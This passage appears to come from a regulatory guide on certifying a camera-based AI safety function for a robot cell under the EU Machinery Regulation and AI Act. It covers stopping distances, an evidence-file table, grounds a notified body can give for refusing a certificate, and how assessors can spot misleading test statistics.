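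If the light curtain reacts in 0.02 seconds, the relay opens in 0.03 seconds and the brakes take 0.40 seconds, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.72 m before the arm stops. The curtain must be at least that far from the nearest point the arm can reach, plus an allowance for someone who leans or reaches through the beams.

A light curtain at the entrance also doesn't detect a person who is already inside. A worker might walk in and crouch behind a cabinet, and a colleague outside might then press the reset button. The Machinery Regulation requires either that the operator can make sure nobody is in the danger zone or that the control system prevents a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must warn people early enough for them to get out or prevent the start. If the manufacturer relies on the camera to block the restart, the camera is part of a safety function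 again and needs evidence for it, so it is simpler to put the reset button where the operator can see the whole cell.

With the curtain in place, the camera can still be useful, for example by slowing the arm when someone approaches the entrance. The AI Act's amended definition of a safety component excludes systems used solely for performance optimisation but covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Renaming the camera therefore doesn't change its status, and the file has to show that the cell is safe with the camera switched off.

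The curtain also weakens a possible defence of the original design, that no camera network performs much better than this one. Under the Machinery Regulation, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. But the objective here is to protect people from the arm, and the curtain shows that existing technology can do so.

### The evidence file

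The file below is for the original design, in which the safety claim depends on the camera. The supplier recorded 30,000 in-domain entries at test sites and staged another 1,000 in steam, in poor light and with a dirty lens. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. "MR" stands for Machinery Regulation.

| Claim | Evidence | Which text asks for it, and with what force | Finding that would lead to refusal |
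|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain definition:** the cell is for dry air, normal light and a clean lens | A limit and a sensor for each condition; records of how often conditions exceed the limits | Law: MR requires the machine's limits, including foreseeable misuse. Draft: ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires a documented domain | The manual excludes steam, but steam drifts in every week and nothing stops the arm |
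| **Monitor purpose:** it stops the arm when steam or dirt hides a person | A list of hazardous errors and the measure that handles each one | Law: MR requires a description of the protective measures. Guidance: TR 5469 lists the types of fault among its points on monitors | No measure covers a worker in grey in clear air |
| **Test data:** the recordings represent actual use | Sites, dates, selection rules, and separate sets for tuning and testing | Law: MR requires a description of data and testing for sensor-controlled safety, where appropriate. Draft: ISO/IEC 24029-3 gives more detail | No test recording shows a person in steam |
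| **Error rates:** the network misses 0.1% of people in domain and 2% outside | 30 of 30,000 (0.07–0.14%); 20 of 1,000 (1.2–3.1%) | Law: MR requires test reports. Guidance: TR 5469 mentions confidence intervals | The upper end of an interval exceeds the rate assumed in the risk assessment |
| **Joint failure:** the monitor fails to catch 60% and 10% of these misses | 18 of 30 (41–77%); 2 of 20 (1–32%), all on the network's own errors | None | The combined rate is too high for the risk, as it is here |
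| **Response time:** the arm stops before it can reach a person | At 1 m/s, a stop takes 0.60 s from the error, and contact would take 0.90 s | Law: MR requires that people cannot reach moving parts. No text sets a time | The supplier timed the stop from the alarm, and the full time is too long |
| **Fallback test:** the relay stops the arm, and the arm stays stopped | Stops in steam with the heaviest tray; a cut cable; slowly clearing steam | Law: MR requires that a component failure stops the arm, that restarts are safe, and that users can test safety functions | The arm restarts beside a hidden mannequin when the alarm clears |
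| **Threshold control:** nobody at the factory can set an unsafe threshold | Access rules, a locked range, and a log of changes | Law: MR prohibits changes to settings that could lead to hazardous situations | Everyone on the shift knows the password |
| **Field audit:** the supplier checks outputs that the monitor accepted | Sample size, a second sensor, and a limit that triggers action | Draft: ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires retests. Law by August 2028: requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on post-market monitoring | Before the new rules apply, probably none on this point alone |

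A notified body must refuse a type-examination certificate if the design doesn't meet the regulation's essential requirements, and it must give detailed reasons. An assessor who refuses a certificate over a missing confidence interval therefore has to connect the gap to a legal requirement. For example, the assessor could explain that without the interval the supplier has not shown that errors in the control system cannot lead to a hazardous situation.

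The evidence on joint failure is decisive here, although none of these texts explicitly requires it. The notified body can still refuse, because that evidence shows that people can reach a moving arm. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends of the intervals for undetected misses gives a rough range of 3.5 to 10.7 missed people a year. Even 3.5 is almost 90 times the SIL 1 limit, so more test data would not bring the design within that limit.

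The law is much firmer on the alarm threshold. The Machinery Regulation rules out changes to settings, by the machine or its operators, that could create a hazardous situation. It also requires the control system to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software for five years after each upload. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the assessor would have to argue about whether a new threshold was a substantial modification.

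Both the Machinery Regulation and the draft standard prEN 18228 put safer design before protective devices such as the camera. IEC's TR 5469 covers AI only as part of protective measures, so a file that follows it closely may contain no discussion of design changes.

If the manufacturer adds the curtain and the supplier later obtains a certificate for another use of the camera unit, the certificate will last at most five years. The supplier must tell the notified body about any modification that may affect conformity, and such a modification needs additional approval. Retraining the network would almost certainly count as such a modification.

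### How such a file can mislead

**The OOD test data may be too easy.** Suppose the supplier tests the monitor on 1,000 steamy images, 900 with dense steam and 100 with thin steam. The monitor flags 99% of the dense images and 35% of the thin ones, so the supplier reports a detection rate of 93% in the file. In the factory the proportions are reversed, and the monitor would flag only 41% of steamy images. Testing on images from an unrelated public collection can inflate the detection rate even more.

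An assessor can suspect this problem when the file gives a single detection rate with no breakdown by severity. A quick check is whether a trivial measure, such as average image contrast, separates the two sets as well as the monitor does. If it does, the test was too easy to show that the monitor is any good.

**A threshold tuned on the test set.** Suppose the acceptable miss rate is 10%, and the test contains 20 people whom the network missed. The supplier sorts the monitor's 20 scores for these people and sets the threshold at the third lowest. Any monitor would then miss exactly two of the 20, or 10%. On new cases, the monitor would miss about 14% on average, and there is a one-in-twenty chance that its true miss rate is above 28%. A monitor with random scores would pass this test too, but it would raise false alarms on about 86% of acceptable images.

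Warning signs include a miss rate that exactly equals the limit, a threshold such as 0.7813 that matches the score of one of the test images, a file that gives no date for the threshold, and a file that describes only one set of images. The best check is to run the monitor on new recordings with the threshold locked and measure both the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

**Rejections left out of the accuracy figure.** Without the monitor, the network detected the person in 980 of the 1,000 staged entries, an accuracy of 98.0%. Suppose the monitor raised an alarm in 850 of these entries, including 18 of the 20 in which the network was wrong. The network was right in 148 of the remaining 150, so the file reports an accuracy of 98.7%. This small improvement comes from a system that gave an answer in only 15% of the entries, so the arm would hardly run in steam.

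An assessor can spot the omission by comparing the number of images in the test plan with the number behind the accuracy figure. The plan lists 1,000 entries, but the accuracy figure covers 150, perhaps under a label such as "valid images". The assessor should ask what happened to the other 850 and how many of them the network would have got right.
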